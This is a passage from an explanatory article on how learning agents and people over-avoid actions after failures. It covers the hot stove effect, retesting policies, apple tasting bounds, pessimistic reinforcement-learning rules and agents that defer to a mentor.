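This happens once β exceeds 3 when α = 0.5, but only once β exceeds 9 when α = 0.2. A slower learner can therefore favour the better-looking option more strongly before it happens.

### Evidence from people

In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa, 2009), 42 students chose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One gave 4 points on 80% of clicks and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.2. The other always gave 3. The students chose the button with the higher average 48% of the time, compared with 63% in an earlier experiment with the same payoffs. Three students tried it exactly once. Fujikawa attributes the low share to the hot stove effect, but ordinary dislike of risk could also have contributed.

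*Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* tested the explanation more directly by showing some participants what the other option would have paid. Participants who saw only their own results chose the better option 44% of the time after an option had improved and 67% of the time after one had got worse. For those who saw both results, the figures were 52% and 64%. Missing information therefore seems to explain only about half of the gap.

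### An action that works 80% of the time

Suppose an action succeeds 80% of the time and the agent excludes it at its first failure. The chance that it is still available after ten tries is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If the only alternative succeeds 50% of the time, the agent will average about 52 successes in its first 100 tasks, instead of the 80 it would average by keeping the first action.

The next table compares this rule with two that are slower to exclude an action. In the last column, the agent uses the 50% action for ten tasks after each exclusion, then tries the better action again without counting its earlier failures.

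| The agent excludes the action after | Chance of surviving ten tries | Average uses before exclusion | Long-run success, permanent exclusion | Long-run success, retest after ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its first failure | 11% | 5 | 50% | 60% |
| Its second failure in total | 38% | 10 | 50% | 65% |
| Two failures in a row | 73% | 30 | 50% | 72.5% |

Waiting for a second failure before excluding a good action only delays the mistake. Even if the two failures must come in a row, the action has just a 3% chance of avoiding exclusion over 100 tries. The confidence rule for exclusion avoids this mistake by comparing the failure rate with a threshold, but it needs more attempts before it can exclude anything. Retesting works even with the rule that excludes actions soonest, because no exclusion is final.

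Letting a ban expire doesn't guarantee a retest, because if the agent's policy now favours the 50% action, it may never return to the banned one. A retest also corrects only rejections caused by bad luck. If a faulty test rejects the action every time, the agent needs a different checker.

Retests are wasted when the excluded action is bad. If the action always fails, retesting it after every ten tasks uses about 91 of the next 1,000 tasks and loses about 45 successes. If the agent instead doubles the wait after each failed retest, from 10 tasks to 20, 40 and so on, it makes only six retests and loses three successes. The 80% action would still have a 96% chance of passing at least one of its first two retests.

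*Hot Stove Effect* explains that friends and employers also lead people to retry things they would otherwise have avoided. In Toyokawa and Gaissmaier's simulations, learners who partly copied the majority's choices often escaped the bias against the risky option, although very strong copying could make things worse.

A group of software agents loses this advantage if it shares one exclusion list, because one agent's bad luck then excludes the action for all. Suppose ten agents keep separate lists, and each excludes an action that succeeds 80% of the time after its first failure. After ten tries each, there is a 68% chance that at least one agent still uses the action. With a shared list, the chance that the action is still in use after the group's first ten tries is only 11%.

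### Apple tasting and the price of retesting

Learning theorists call a related problem *apple tasting*. Someone sorts apples by their appearance, uses those that seem good and throws the rest away. They discover their mistake if they use a bad apple, but not if they throw away a good one. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) credits the formal version to Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. In that version, a learner predicts 1 or 0 at each step and finds out the true label only after predicting 1.

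Occasionally tasting an apple that looks bad solves the problem, but at a price. Suppose one of 16 sorting rules is always right. As with 16 advisers of whom one never errs, a learner that sees every label and follows the majority of the remaining rules makes at most 4 mistakes. A learner with apple-tasting feedback can use the same method and also taste each rejected apple with probability *p*. On average, it throws away at most 1/*p* good apples before it discovers each of its four possible mistakes. Over *T* apples, it also tastes at most *p* × *T* bad ones as retests. The total expected cost is therefore at most

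4/*p* + *p* × *T*

This is lowest when *p* = √(4/*T*).

| Apples | Best retest rate | Limit on expected cost | Cost per apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2% | 400 | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 4,000 | 0.4% |

Missing feedback causes extra mistakes, but their total grows more slowly than the number of apples. *Apple Tasting* (2023) counts a class of rules as learnable, when one of the rules is perfect, if mistakes become a vanishing share of all rounds. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that if learners can meet this standard when they see every label, they can also meet it with missing labels and without random choices. An agent therefore doesn't have to choose its retests at random.

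The calculation assumes that tasting a bad apple and wasting a good one do equal harm. If tasting a bad apple does as much harm as wasting 100 good ones, the best retest rate for 10,000 apples falls from 2% to 0.2%. An agent can also reduce the harm from retesting by choosing when to do it, for example by trying a doubtful grip on an empty box. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version of the problem in which the learner has some of this freedom, because the learner chooses which item to judge next.

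### Rules that assume the worst

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, designed his algorithm to judge each action by its worst result, because a good average can hide a disastrous outcome. In terms of rewards, the agent updates the value of action *a* in state *s* as follows:

new value = min(old value, *r* + γ × best value in the next state)

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, and γ discounts later rewards. The value can never rise, so one bad result lowers it permanently.

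*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces Heger's example of when it is sensible to avoid the policy with the higher average reward. One policy yields 311 on average but can yield as little as 44, while another always yields 310 (leaving out a later reward that is the same for both). Choosing the second policy gives up only 1 point on average and removes the risk of getting 266 points less.

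But the rule doesn't account for how likely the worst result is. In a single-step task where success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the 80% action and the 50% action both end up with a value of 0, so the agent can't tell which is better.

In 2003, Gaskett tested Heger's rule in a simulated world with a cliff, where actions had partly random results. García and Fernández report that the rule was extremely pessimistic. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, summarise the finding as showing that such pessimism does more harm than good. One likely reason is that if a slip is possible on every route, every route has the same worst case. Gaskett proposed a milder rule, which assumes only some probability of taking the worst action at each later step.

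### When one failure cannot be undone

Avoidance requires at least one failure to learn from, so it can't help if the first failure destroys the robot. Retesting an excluded action can also be a mistake if a failure could destroy the robot. Suppose the excluded action has a 50% chance of being the one that succeeds 80% of the time, and the agent has 100 more parcels to move with either that action or one that succeeds 50% of the time. A retest could then gain at most 15 deliveries on average. If the retest also has a 1% chance of wrecking a robot that would otherwise deliver 10,000 other parcels, the expected loss is 100 deliveries, so the agent shouldn't retest the action.

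Cohen and Hutter designed a theoretical agent for such cases. It considers many possible models of the world and gives each a probability based on what it has observed. It keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds a set threshold, such as 95%. The agent then scores each policy by its expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest score.

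For example, suppose a robot can take a known route with a value of 0.7 or a new one whose value depends on which model is right:

| Model | Probability | Value of the new route |
|---|---|---|
| The floor is dry | 60% | 0.9 |
| The floor is damp | 36% | 0.8 |
| The floor has a hole | 4% | 0 |

With β = 0.95, the first two models are enough, so the worst value for the new route is 0.8 and the robot takes it. With β = 0.97, the robot must also consider the hole, so it stays on the known route. Unlike Heger's rule, this method uses the average result within each model. An occasional failure doesn't make the 80% action look as bad as the 50% one, provided the plausible models give similar success rates for each action.

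Such an agent would explore very little on its own, so it can let a *mentor* choose for it. The mentor may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. The agent is more likely to defer when the mentor seems able to get much more reward than it would. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. With a large enough β, it also has a high probability of never being the first to cause an event from a broad class chosen in advance, even if its designers never specified which events were bad.

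These proofs assume an idealised agent whose set of models includes the true one, and its calculations are too demanding to carry out in general. The mentor can also cause a disaster, and the guarantee doesn't stop the agent from repeating events that have already happened.

### When every known action has failed

Suppose a robot has excluded all three of its ways to pick up a parcel, because each has failed at least once.

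| Action | Failures | Time lost per failure | Parcels since last failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip from above | 2 of 10 | 2 minutes | 5 |
| Grip from the side | 6 of 10 | 1 minute | 40 |
| Suction cup | 1 of 1 | 5 minutes | 300 |

Ranking the actions by their worst recorded failure, as Heger's rule does, favours the side grip. Ranking them by average time lost favours the grip from above, which loses 0.4 minutes per attempt, compared with 0.6 for the side grip. The average is the better guide here because all the failures are minor and the robot has tried both grips ten times. If one of the failures could injure someone, the ranking should put severity first.

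If the robot lifts its oldest ban first, as tabu search does, it will try the suction cup again. This makes sense if the cause of the failure may have gone away, for instance because someone has replaced the cup. The cup has also failed only once, which is weak evidence against it. But the age of a ban is no evidence that the action has become safe, so the robot should first test the cup where dropping a parcel does little damage.

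Searching for a new action is most useful when failures do little harm. A coding agent can write another program and run it in an isolated environment, but a robot that tries a new movement may break something. If every program fails, including several that use quite different methods, the agent should consider whether the checker is wrong before it excludes more programs.

Asking for help takes someone's time, but it is the safest choice when waiting does no harm and a failure could be permanent. Cohen and Hutter's agent always asks for help when its best policy has a worst-case value of 0. García and Fernández describe several methods in which an agent asks a teacher for advice. They note that the teacher can be a person or a simple control program, and needn't be an expert.

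When the robot asks for help, it should ask a person to choose the next action, not just to approve the robot's plan. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who would never choose a dangerous sequence of actions may still fail to recognise one when watching the agent.
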